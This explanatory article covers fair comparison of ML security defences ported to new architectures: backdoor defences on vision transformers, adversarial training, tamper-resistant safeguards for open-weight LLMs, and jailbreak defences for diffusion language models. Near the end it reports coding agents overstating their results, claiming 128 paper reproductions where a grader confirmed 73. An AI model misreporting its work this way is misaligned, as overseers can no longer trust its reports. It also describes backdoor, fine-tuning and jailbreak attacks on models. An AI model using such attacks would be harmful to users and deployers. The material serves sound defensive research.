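# Fair comparison of security defences ported to new model families

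## What it means to port a defence and compare it fairly

In machine-learning security, a defence is a method meant to make a model resist a specified kind of attack. Researchers usually develop a defence on one model family, a group of models that share an architecture or a developer's training line, and report how well it works there. To use the defence on a different family, someone has to adapt it to run there, and the adapted version is called a port. Papers that propose a new defence often compare it with baselines, which can be ports of older defences or a model with no defence at all. Whoever ports a defence makes many decisions that its inventors never faced, and any of them can change the score.

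Backdoor defences for image classifiers illustrate the problem. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and usually relabels them as a class the attacker has chosen. A model trained on these data handles ordinary images correctly but assigns any image with the trigger to the attacker's class. Many defences were first developed for convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image and shrink it in stages. Vision transformers (ViTs) instead cut the image into patches and pass these through a stack of similar blocks, in which every patch can draw on every other. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), defences that work well on convolutional models lose much of their performance on ViTs. It is hard to tell whether this is because the ideas behind the defences don't work on ViTs or because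 the defences were poorly adapted to them.

### One defence on two model families

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called Trapping and Removing, which adds a small second branch to the network, running from the input straight to the classifier. Triggers are simple and look alike from image to image, so the small branch learns them sooner than the main network does. Extra terms in the training loss push the two branches to learn different things. After training, the defender removes the small branch, which also removes the backdoor.

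On a convolutional network, the branch has one convolutional layer for each point at which the main network halves the image. A standard ViT has no such points, so this rule can't be applied. The core of Zhu and colleagues' port was to build the branch from transformer blocks instead, half as many as in the main network, which meant six for a twelve-block ViT.

Trapping and Removing also has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts. One of them weights the loss term that drives the two branches' predictions apart. Zhu and colleagues set it to 1 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On a set of German traffic signs, the defence kept failing until they raised the weight to 2, so they started training at 2 and lowered it to 1 over the first 50 passes through the data. A method's tuning budget is the trials, computing time and human effort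 used to find such values.

Every defence also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call it an integral part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the defence's claims. In the main threat model for Trapping and Removing, the attacker can alter the training data but does not know the model's architecture or loss function. The defender controls training, has no spare clean images, and does not know whether the data contain a backdoor. Unlike Trapping and Removing, Fine-Pruning, a much-used baseline from 2018, needs clean images. As *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024) describes it, the method removes neurons that stay dormant on clean images and then tunes the model on clean data.

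### Why one score is not enough

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, here the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Utility is how well the defended model still performs its ordinary task, which for a classifier usually means accuracy on clean images.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten attacks on ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, with CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the backdoored models averaged 94.50% clean accuracy and a 94.54% attack success rate, so accuracy alone did not reveal the backdoors. Attack success alone is also misleading, because a ruined model that puts every image into one harmless class has an attack success rate of zero. Less extreme versions of this occur with real defences. A baseline known as PDB cut average attack success to 1.50%, compared with 4.32% for another, V&B, but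 PDB's accuracy was only 81.70%, while V&B's was 92.92%.

Some researchers fold the two scores into one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, report a defence effectiveness rate:

DER = ½ × (1 + fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy)

Both falls are fractions, and a negative fall counts as zero. Applied to the averages above, the formula gives PDB about 0.90 and V&B about 0.94, which reverses their order on attack success. It also gives 0.50 to a defence that does nothing and about 0.55 to the ruined model, so a defence can get a middling value without being useful. The formula weights a point of accuracy the same as a point of attack success, but a user who fears a rare but damaging attack might prefer a different weighting. Printing both scores lets readers choose their own.

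### What a measured gap contains

On ResNet-18, Trapping and Removing left an average attack success rate of 0.44%, compared with 20.63% for the older Fine-Pruning, and also had higher accuracy. For ViTs, Zhu and colleagues compared their port only with undefended models. Finding out which defence is better on a ViT would require porting Fine-Pruning too and measuring the gap, which would depend on six factors.

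Readers care about the methods themselves, but a method's official code and someone else's reimplementation can behave differently, and even official code can produce results that differ from the published ones. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, reran the published code for four methods of biological data analysis. None reproduced its paper's numbers exactly, though the papers' conclusions held.

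Tuning matters a lot for methods like Fine-Pruning. Wu and colleagues found that attack success and accuracy both depended very strongly on the pruning-defence settings they varied. The best of many trials also tends to beat the best of a few, even with the same method, by a calculable amount.

Porting a defence can also require changes that the original paper doesn't specify. Fine-Pruning doesn't say where to prune a ViT, and two papers that report results under its name pruned different parts. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) pruned the layer that turns image patches into vectors. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) pruned neurons inside all twelve transformer blocks and described this as stricter than pruning only the last block.

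If an attack is too weak, even a broken port of a defence can look nearly perfect. Zhu and colleagues first poisoned 1% of the training images, the default for the attack they used on ViTs. On the two smaller ViTs, the attack failed even without the defence, with success rates of 0.19% and 0.15%, so the rates of 0.13% and 0.14% with the defence can't show whether it works. When they poisoned 10% of the images, attack success on the undefended models rose to about 98%, and the defence reduced it to 0.76% and 0.61%.

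Chance also affects the results. The seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, can determine which images the attacker poisons. Wu and colleagues note that attack performance often varies widely when researchers repeat an evaluation with a new random selection.

As bookkeeping, one can write the measured gap as a sum:

measured gap = method + code + tuning + port changes + attack strength + chance

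The terms can affect each other. For example, a bug in the code can shift the best learning rate. But the sum makes it easy to see how a better method can lose the comparison. In the invented figures below, both defences keep the same clean accuracy, and lower attack success is better.

| Invented example: attack success rate on a ViT | Older defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| With good settings and a good port | 6% | 9% |
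| Added by keeping a learning rate from convolutional networks | +7 points | 0 |
| Added by pruning only the last block | +5 points | 0 |
| Result in the published table | 18% | 9% |

The older defence is actually better by 3 points, but it loses by 9 in this comparison. Fixing only the learning rate would bring it to 11%, and fixing only the port would bring it to 13%, so it would lose either way. A careful reviewer who found one fault and had it corrected would see the same ranking and become more confident in the wrong answer.

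### Three questions behind one results table

Evaluating a ported defence involves three separate questions, each of which needs its own procedure: how the defence performs as shipped, how well it performs after a stated amount of tuning, and whether its underlying idea works on the new model family. Readers often rely on a single table to answer all three.

To learn how a defence performs as shipped, the tester runs the official code unchanged, with its default settings. This suits a practitioner who has no time for experiments, and Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) used default settings in their own tests for *SoK*, a survey of 183 backdoor-defence papers. If the code does not run, the tester reports that as the result. Some defences will fail this way, because according to Wu and colleagues three of the pruning methods in their benchmark need information from batch-normalisation layers,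 which standard ViTs lack. Using default settings is not a fair test of what the methods could achieve, however, because a new defence's defaults may come from experiments on ViTs, while an older defence's defaults come from experiments on convolutional networks.

Measuring performance after tuning removes that imbalance if every method gets the same stated budget, say 20 trials, but the result can mislead practitioners. Under the threat model of Trapping and Removing, the defender does not know whether a backdoor exists and so cannot measure attack success. Yet Zhu and colleagues used attack success as one of two scores for choosing the loss weight, and the right value differed between photographs and traffic signs. A defender with a third kind of data would have to choose the weight without that score. If the 20 trials are scored partly by attack success, the comparison measures how well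 each defence works for someone who already has the attack.

Testing the idea behind a defence requires even more freedom. The tester may redesign the method for the new architecture and need not spend equal effort on every candidate, since one sound port is enough to show that an idea can work. The same freedom would invalidate a test of the method as shipped. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports this kind of exploration. Its port to ViTs masks parts of the vectors that pass between blocks and drops the sparsity loss term. The paper presents the outcome as preliminary, with other parts of the transformer still to try.

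A failed port is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *One Pixel is All I Need*, pruning the patch layer hurt clean accuracy faster than it hurt the backdoor, which may reflect a weakness of Fine-Pruning itself or only of pruning that layer. The failure in *DF-LoGiT* is stronger evidence against the idea of pruning dormant neurons, because the neurons that carry that backdoor are highly active on clean images, so the method will miss them in any layer. Successful ports also need careful interpretation. Zhu and colleagues trained their main convolutional models from scratch on poisoned data, but they fine-tuned ViTs that had started out clean. They say that normal and backdoor knowledge are separate from the start in that setting, so their good ViT results reflect an easier setting as well as a working port.

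### The head start of the proposed method

Most comparisons of defences appear in papers that propose one of them, and this biases the results even when everyone is honest. *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2012) describes several causes. Researchers look for a programming error when their own new method gives a bad result, but tend to accept a bad result from a rival method. They may also set the rival's parameters badly or pick a variant that specialists know to be inferior. And they refine their own method by trial and error on the same data they report, so their method, unlike its rivals, ends up fitted to those data.

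Other fields have tried to measure the effect. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, looked at pairs of methods for cleaning up one type of genetic data. In the papers that introduced the newer method of a pair, it beat the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). In later comparisons by people who had invented neither, it won 64.3% of the time. The newer methods were still better overall, but much less reliably than their inventors reported. The number of comparisons is small, and overlaps between the studies ruled out the usual statistical tests. Some of the drop may also come from publication bias, since a method that loses in its inventors' own tests is seldom published. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of techniques for data in which one class is rare, found that 68 of 69 studies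 proposing a method ranked it best overall. The exception was also the only study with a preregistered protocol.

None of this evidence concerns security, but the same mechanisms easily apply there, and porting probably strengthens them. Zhu and colleagues tried four sizes of branch on a ViT, from one block to nine, and attack success ranged from 2.69% down to 0.07%. A baseline gets that kind of tuning only if somebody chooses to do it. The two ports of Fine-Pruning described above come from papers that propose attacks, so the researchers had nothing to gain from making the defence work. Carlini and colleagues add a hazard specific to defences, which is that people who have worked on one for a long time can easily believe it holds, especially when the standard attacks fail against it.

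A drop in performance in a new setting does not prove bias. Nießl and colleagues paired up their four methods and tested each on the study design originally used for the other. Three of the four did worse, mainly because the data sets were different. Nießl and colleagues do not assume that anyone rigged a design. They suggest that expertise may have differed, or that a method may have been used outside the setting it was made for. This second explanation applies to every ported baseline by definition, but not to a defence developed on the target family.

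## Choosing an implementation and checking that it works

Before porting an older defence, a tester needs a working copy of it on the models it was made for. This can come from model weights that the authors trained with the defence and released, the authors' official code, the version in a shared benchmark, or new code written from the paper. Often some of these don't exist. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check what came with 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. About 33% came with code, data and weights, 44% had code but no weights, and 13% had no code.

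### Four sources for a baseline

Using released weights keeps the most constant. The tester gets the exact network that the authors trained, with their settings, data and random seed, so the tester can't make mistakes in training but can still make them in the evaluation. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the released weights for a defence called TAR in *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark of safeguards for language models whose weights anyone can download. The model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. But 22% of its responses did not give the letter of an answer, and the scoring script counted those as wrong. A second grader that read the full responses put the score at 24%, still far below the 40% or more that other defended models reached.

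Released weights can't show how a defence performs on a model family its authors never applied it to. Hossain and colleagues found released weights for five defences, all of them versions of Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each of these defences is a training procedure, and the weights are the result of running it on one starting model, so they don't fit into a network from another family, such as Alibaba's Qwen3. Testing the defence on Qwen3 requires code to run the procedure on that model.

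Using the official code keeps the procedure constant, including details the paper omits, while the tester changes the model. But the code may not match the published experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues studied 100 papers closely and found seven whose released model card or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper. Software packages the code needs can also be unavailable for the tester's hardware, and replacing one is itself a small port.

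A shared benchmark tests every defence under the same conditions, including the same data, attacks and scoring. But its maintainers usually have to adapt or rewrite each defence to fit a common interface, and any mistake they make in doing so affects everyone who uses the benchmark.

A programmer who reimplements a defence from its paper has to guess whatever the paper leaves out. The new code does not inherit bugs from the official code, but it can easily introduce others. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort by Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the official code and succeeded with 162 (64%).

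When a paper proposes a new defence, its inventors run the experiments, so the new method always runs in its official code. If the baselines are reimplementations, only they can contain reimplementation errors. These errors usually weaken a method, so they tend to favour the new defence.

### DEEPSEC and its critics

The best-known case of faulty rewrites is DEEPSEC, a platform presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. Ling and colleagues built it by rewriting many attacks and defences to fit one interface, and used it to compare them. The attacks used adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

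One of the defences was PGD adversarial training, developed by Madry and colleagues. At each training step, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the small change to each image that raises the network's loss the most, and the network then trains on the changed images. In symbols, the training procedure looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

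where x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change, ε the largest change allowed, f_θ the network and L the loss.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, found three errors in DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training. The loss included clean images, although the method should train only on adversarially changed ones. The network was small, but Madry and colleagues had specified a large one because resisting attacks takes more capacity than classifying clean images. Training stopped after 20 passes through the data, but the method needs 83 to converge. DEEPSEC then ranked PGD adversarial training below an older and weaker form of adversarial training, which contradicted earlier results.

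The attacks had errors too. DEEPSEC reported that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple one-step attack, succeeded 30.4% of the time on a model that reads handwritten digits. Carlini's implementation succeeded 66% of the time on the same model. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because 16 runs of DEEPSEC's code had a mean of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean. Another attack reached 76% in DEEPSEC but 95% with the official implementation in CleverHans, a public library of attacks. All four attacks and the one defence that Carlini examined had at least one significant flaw.

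It is less clear how much the three training errors contributed to the false ranking. Carlini wrote only that they were "possibly" the reason, and reported no rerun with the errors corrected. DEEPSEC also tested the defended models on adversarial examples made against an undefended one, and it averaged results across attacks, whereas a security test should use the result of the most successful attack. Either choice could have helped produce the same ranking. DEEPSEC is still strong evidence that a benchmark with badly broken baselines can pass peer review at a leading security conference.

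Carlini opened a discussion on the DEEPSEC project's code page, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). The DEEPSEC team replied that the paper considers only attackers who know the model but are unaware of any defence. They argued that stronger attacks depend on the attacker's skill, so nobody can prove that a given one is the best, and added that users could attack most of the defended models by swapping a model file. This is a fair answer on the threat model if the paper's conclusions keep to that limit, but it does not address the loss, the network or the length of training. Carlini replied that a speaker at another security conference had already quoted DEEPSEC to argue that defences work against attackers with full access to the model.

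In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 models whose original code and trained weights were available, and remeasured each model's clean accuracy. In an appendix, they cite DEEPSEC's faults and say they used original code and models to prevent implementation errors. Adversarially trained models were the most robust in their tests.

The drawback of this solution was that each defence kept the network its authors had chosen. On CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training and the related method TRADES used the same large network, so their scores can be compared directly. DeepDefense used a simple five-layer network, and ADP combined three networks of 110 layers each. If PGD adversarial training beats DeepDefense, the reason may be the method or the network. Dong and colleagues avoided DEEPSEC's mistakes by not porting anything, so their benchmark doesn't show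 which method would perform best on a shared architecture.

### An acceptance test before porting

Carlini advised anyone who reimplements a method to compare the result with existing implementations. For a defence ported to a new model family, this advice can be made into a three-step test.

1. **Reproduce a published result in the source setting.** The tester picks one result and copies its model, data, attack and metric. Salunkhe and colleagues have a useful rule for choosing it: take the cheapest experiment that still supports the paper's main claim. The tester should run the undefended model as well, to confirm that the attack works.
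2. **Compare the new code with the official code on the same inputs.** Both programs get the same weights and the same batch of data, with all random choices fixed. The tester compares the outputs first, then each term of the loss, then the gradients, and finally the weights after one update. The first disagreement shows roughly where the bug is.
3. **Port the accepted version.** The tester makes one change at a time and repeats the first test whenever a change touches shared code. A bug then shows up in a setting where the right answer is known.

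The tester should set the tolerance for the first step before running anything, since almost any miss can look acceptable afterwards. Random variation gives a starting point. Suppose that repeated runs of the experiment have a standard deviation s, the paper reports one run, and the tester averages n runs. Even with identical code, the difference between the two results then has a standard deviation of

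s × √(1 + 1/n)

If the results are roughly normally distributed, a tolerance of twice this value passes a correct copy about 95% of the time. With three runs and s = 1 point, the tolerance is about 2.3 points. With s = 6.8 points, which Carlini measured for DEEPSEC's FGSM, it is almost 16 points. That is very loose, but it would still have caught a difference between 30.4% and 66%.

The tolerance must also be smaller than the defence's published effect, or code that does nothing can pass. It should apply in both directions, because if the copy does much better than the paper reports, the tester may have used a weaker attack or a different metric.

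Carlini's unfinished draft of the DEEPSEC critique contains an example of the second step. DEEPSEC and CleverHans used different software frameworks, so Carlini copied the weights of DEEPSEC's model into the framework CleverHans used. The copy gave the same predicted class and confidence as the original on every training and test image. Carlini then attacked the copy with CleverHans and succeeded 61% of the time (the final critique gives 66%, for Carlini's own implementation). When Carlini tested the same adversarial images on DEEPSEC's original model, they also succeeded 61% of the time, so the fault was in DEEPSEC's attack code and not in the copied model.

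Comparing losses would have exposed one of the errors in DEEPSEC's adversarial training within seconds. For example, if a batch had an average loss of 0.2 on clean images and 1.4 on changed ones (invented figures), correct code would return 1.4, while code that weights the two equally would return 0.8. But this comparison can't detect a network that is too small or training that stops too early, because both programs return the same loss for the same network. Those errors only show up when the tester tries to reproduce a full result. Reproducing a result isn't enough on its own, because two errors can cancel out in the final score.

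If there is no official code, the tester has to check parts of the new code against whatever numbers the paper gives, such as the results of intermediate experiments.

### When the official code fails to reproduce the paper

Small misses are normal, as the reruns by Nießl and colleagues showed. For a larger miss, the tester can narrow down the cause by running any released weights through the official evaluation script. If the weights reach the published score, the problem is probably in training; otherwise it is more likely to be in the evaluation, the data or the software versions. After that, the tester can compare the configuration files with the paper and write to the authors.

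If the miss remains unexplained, adjusting settings until the number matches would only show that some combination of settings produces it. When Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild published attacks in *CIPHER*, they sensibly allowed repairs that fixed engineering faults but not ones that tuned settings towards the published result. A baseline that still fails can stay in the comparison if the table gives both the published and the reproduced number. The tester can also publish the failure; NeurIPS, for example, invited reproductions of published claims in a 2026 call for papers.

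Official code can also reproduce a paper's results and still be wrong. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, whose paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the previous best defence. The evaluation code had a bug that hid the gradients an attack needs. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy, the share of attacked images it still classified correctly, to 0%. The Sabre team then changed the defence and added a component that the paper had not described. The new version had a second bug, and correcting one more line reduced robust accuracy to below baseline levels.

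Sabre's official code could easily have passed the first step of the acceptance test, because that step only measures agreement with the paper. Checking whether the paper attacked its own defence properly requires a separate test.

### How TamperBench checked seven defences

Hossain and colleagues ported seven defences into their benchmark. Most of them train a language model so that it keeps refusing harmful requests even after someone fine-tunes it, which means training it further on new data. For most of their checks they used StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Lower is safer. For four of the seven, they report results with and without the defence:

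| Defence | Check | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Llama-2-7B after a fine-tuning attack, StrongREJECT | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| CRL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under an automated prompt attack, attack success rate | 15% | 5% |
| CTRL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a fine-tuning attack, StrongREJECT | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average StrongREJECT over five attacks listed in the TAR paper | 0.760 | 0.717 |

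These results show that the code has some effect, but not that the effect is as large as the original's. A faulty copy of Booster with half the proper effect would also have lowered the score. The Booster check was also easy, because the undefended model scored only 0.18 after the attack. In the benchmark's main experiments, undefended models of about the same size averaged 0.82 to 0.85 under malicious attacks. The effect for TAR is small and can't be compared with a published figure, because the TAR paper measured refusals with a different benchmark.

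The check on T-Vaccine was closer to a real acceptance test. Hossain and colleagues copied most of the official code and repeated a published experiment in which 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Their model gave harmful answers 7% of the time, compared with 14.97% in the paper, and reached 91.2% accuracy on the fine-tuning task, compared with 92.4%. The accuracy matches well, but the harmfulness rate is about half the published one. The copy therefore looks safer than the original, and it would have failed a test that allowed a difference of five percentage points in either direction. For SDD, they repeated another published experiment and found a similar pattern but different numbers. They had also changed a training setting for both SDD and CTRL.

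RSN-Tune is meant to stop harmless fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety training. It finds neurons that are consistently active on harmful requests, leaves out those that the model needs for general tasks, and trains the rest so that the model refuses such requests. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that their version improved StrongREJECT scores after harmless fine-tuning. They then ran the original code and again found no evidence of improvement.

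The second result makes it less likely that the rewrite caused the failure. It doesn't show that RSN-Tune is useless, because the test may have differed from the paper's in some way that matters. In the main experiments, RSN-Tune ended up within 0.04 of the undefended model on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Without the note about the failed check, readers might take this as evidence that the defence doesn't transfer to Qwen3, when the benchmark never had a working version to begin with. Few comparisons report failed checks, though doing so takes only a sentence or two.

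### Two defences called TAR

Even a faithful copy can be a copy of the wrong thing. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It applies the idea of adversarial training to attacks that change a model's weights. At each step, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model on harmful data. The method measures how well the safeguard survived and then updates the original weights so that it would survive better. The training objective is

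minimise over θ: λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack, L_TR is low when the safeguard still holds, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λ values set the balance between the two losses. The update treats the attacker's change to the weights as fixed, which keeps the computation manageable.

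The strength of the defence depends on what attack(θ) does. In the original code, according to Hossain and colleagues, the simulated attacker takes 64 steps with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The codebase of T-Vaccine, a different defence, contains a version of TAR in which the attacker takes a single step of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Hossain and colleagues call this version TAR-V. In TAR-V, the attack reduces to

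attack(θ) = θ − η × ∇L_attack(θ)

where η is the step size and L_attack is the loss that the attacker tries to lower. This is far cheaper to compute, but the defence only ever trains against the very start of an attack.

An experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues suggests why that could matter. With one choice of L_TR, the model learned to raise the attacker's loss sharply for the first few steps, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so the attacker recovered quickly. With another choice, the model eventually resisted throughout the simulated attack. Simulating only one attack step can't distinguish these outcomes. The evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the loss, not the number of steps, and Hossain and colleagues report no direct comparison of TAR with TAR-V.

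*TamperBench* has three different things under the name of TAR, and each appears in a different comparison:

- The survey of 21 models used the weights that Tamirisa and colleagues released. They lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but with the large loss in MMLU-Pro described above.
- The comparison of seven defences on three models used a port of the original code. It lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B.
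- The comparison of default with tuned settings used TAR-V.

Hossain and colleagues label TAR-V clearly, so a careful reader can distinguish the three versions. Their benchmark doesn't show whether tuning helps TAR, because that experiment included only the one-step version. The same limit applies to any paper that takes its TAR baseline from the T-Vaccine codebase. Citing the original paper doesn't identify which version was run, so a comparison should name the repository and give the number of simulated attack steps.

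### Official code or independent code

The main reason to use official code is that if a baseline does badly in its authors' own code, with their settings and on their kind of model, they can't easily say that somebody else broke it. Official code also contains the small decisions that papers leave out. The main argument for independent code is that a method should work from its description. If it works only in one repository, the benefit may come from something the paper doesn't mention, or from a bug, as with Sabre. Carlini, who was very critical of DEEPSEC's rewrites, still thought independent reimplementations can be extremely valuable, as long as somebody compares them with existing code.

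Official code is the better starting point for a ported baseline, because porting requires some rewriting and the tester needs a reference to check the rewritten code against. An independent implementation is most useful when the official result is surprising or a lot depends on it. If the two implementations disagree in the source setting, the tester should find out why before porting either one to a new model family.

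Coding agents have made second implementations much cheaper, but not yet reliable. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers to reproduce, at an average cost of about $12 per attempt. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced the chosen result for 41% of papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 12% of those without code. Muse Spark 1.2 had the best rate for papers without code, at 15%. The three groups contained different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole drop. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and the strongest current models would probably do better.

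Sheng and colleagues did use models from those three families, with repeated audits of the code. Their rebuilt versions of eleven published attacks on image generators differed from the original success rates by 3.3 percentage points on average. That is close enough to show whether an attack broadly works, but not to distinguish two defences that are three points apart.

Agents fail in a way already seen in DEEPSEC. The most common process error in *RECLAIM*, found in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without ever checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In successful runs that required rebuilding a method, the agents checked the rebuilt part against a published figure before using much computing time. Agents also overreported their success, claiming 128 reproductions when an independent grader confirmed 73. Repeated attempts don't always settle whether a paper reproduces.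 Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 2026 event where 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 conference papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of those papers.

A tester can now produce an independent version of every baseline, which few research groups could have done in 2019. But if an agent wrote the code, the acceptance test is the main reason to believe the result, so that agent shouldn't decide whether the code passed.

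## Changing a defence to fit a new architecture

A copy of a defence that passes the acceptance test works on the models the defence was made for. Moving it to another model family usually means changing it, because most defences rely on some property of the model that their papers assume. A tester who knows that property can predict which parts will break.

### What defences take for granted

Many backdoor defences for convolutional networks look for a few channels that carry the backdoor. A channel is the output of one filter, so it is a natural unit to inspect and remove. Some detectors, for example, use only the weights to find channels that can strongly amplify a small change in their input. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* describes these checks as tailored to convolutional models. A ViT passes a vector for each image patch from block to block. A feature can lie along any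 direction in that vector space, spread over many coordinates, so it need not correspond to a single neuron.

The same paper tested whether backdoors in ViTs behave this way. It took the average difference between a model's internal vectors for triggered and clean copies of the same images, which gives a direction r (scaled to length 1). It then removed that direction from every weight matrix W that writes to those vectors:

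W_new = W − r rᵀ W

Removing the backdoor's direction, r, cut average attack success across 33 backdoored models from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. This isn't a practical defence, because finding r requires knowing the trigger, but it shows what a port of channel pruning could miss. Deleting coordinate i is the special case where r has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. The ViT port in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* prunes coordinates, on the hypothesis that backdoor behaviour sits in particular ones. If the backdoor's direction is spread over hundreds of coordinates, pruning a few will leave most of it in place.

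Trapping and Removing relies on the layout of convolutional features. Each block of its small branch computes an attention map, with one value for every position in the image, and multiplies the features by that map. Zhu and colleagues give this as one of three reasons why the branch learns backdoors so quickly, because the map lets the training signal from the trigger through and blocks the signal from the background. Their ViT port keeps the small branch but uses transformer blocks, whose attention mixes information between patches instead of scoring each position once, so this part of the explanation doesn't automatically carry over.

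Defences designed for ViTs have the same problem in reverse. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) relies on what it calls a unique characteristic of ViTs, that processing image patches affects clean and triggered images differently.

Some defences for language models act at fixed layer numbers. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) proposes one such defence. A diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of mask tokens, predicts all of them at once rather than from left to right, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and repeats until no masks are left. The defence adds a vector to the model's internal states at one layer to steer it towards a refusal. A gate at another layer sets the steering strength according to how harmful the response looks so far.

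| Setting | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where steering happens | 25 | 22 | 14 |
| Layer that sets its strength | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Threshold for steering | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.706 |

Lee and colleagues write that the gate comes before the steering layer, so that a single pass through the model can compute the gate and apply the steering. On Dream-7B, the gate comes three layers after the steering layer. Unless this is a misprint, the Dream version has to get the gate from somewhere else, such as the previous step, and the paper doesn't explain how. Changing a layer number to fit a new model can therefore also change the algorithm.

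Perplexity filters depend on the order in which a model writes. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Some attacks add non-fluent text to a prompt, which raises its perplexity. The filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) rejects any prompt whose log perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity is calculated from the probability of each token given only the earlier tokens, which a left-to-right model computes. A diffusion language model fills a gap using the text on both sides, so it doesn't produce these probabilities in normal use.

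The simplest port scores the prompt with a separate left-to-right model. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-2-7B as a separate scorer, but to measure the fluency of responses rather than to filter prompts. A filter like this no longer depends on the protected model. But *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called DIJA that mixes mask tokens into the prompt, and a left-to-right model normally has no mask token. The tester has to delete or replace the masks, and that choice could determine whether the filter rejects the prompt.

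A filter can also fail for reasons unrelated to the port. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent attack prompts. The detector flagged none of them at any threshold, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. The paper calls this a deployment failure rather than a design failure, because the filter was made for a different class of attack. A ported perplexity filter that misses fluent prompts is only reproducing a known limit of the original.

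### Four kinds of change

The changes people make to ported defences have four different purposes, and each calls for different evidence.

| Purpose of the change | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| To make the defence run at all | Transformer blocks in place of convolutional ones in Trapping and Removing | The original part has no counterpart in the target family |
| To rescale a setting to the new size | Two blocks in the small branch for one convolutional network, three for another that halves the image three times | A rule fixed in advance that also gives the original value on the original model |
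| To repair a failure | Fewer passes through the training data for CTRL, described below | Results with the old setting and with the new one |
| To improve the method | A second classifier added to a detector of harmful prompts | Better results where the original already works |

In the last example, Hazimeh and colleagues built on earlier work showing that a simple classifier can often recognise a harmful request from a left-to-right model's internal states as it reads the prompt. They trained such a classifier for LLaDA-8B, and average attack success over nine attacks fell from 63.29% to 11.27%. This classifier is essentially a port of the earlier idea. They then added a second classifier that reads the internal states at the response positions while these are all still masked, states that a left-to-right model doesn't have. Combining the two classifiers reduced attack success to 3.31%.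 They sensibly gave the combination its own name, ReFuse, and reported the prompt classifier's results separately.

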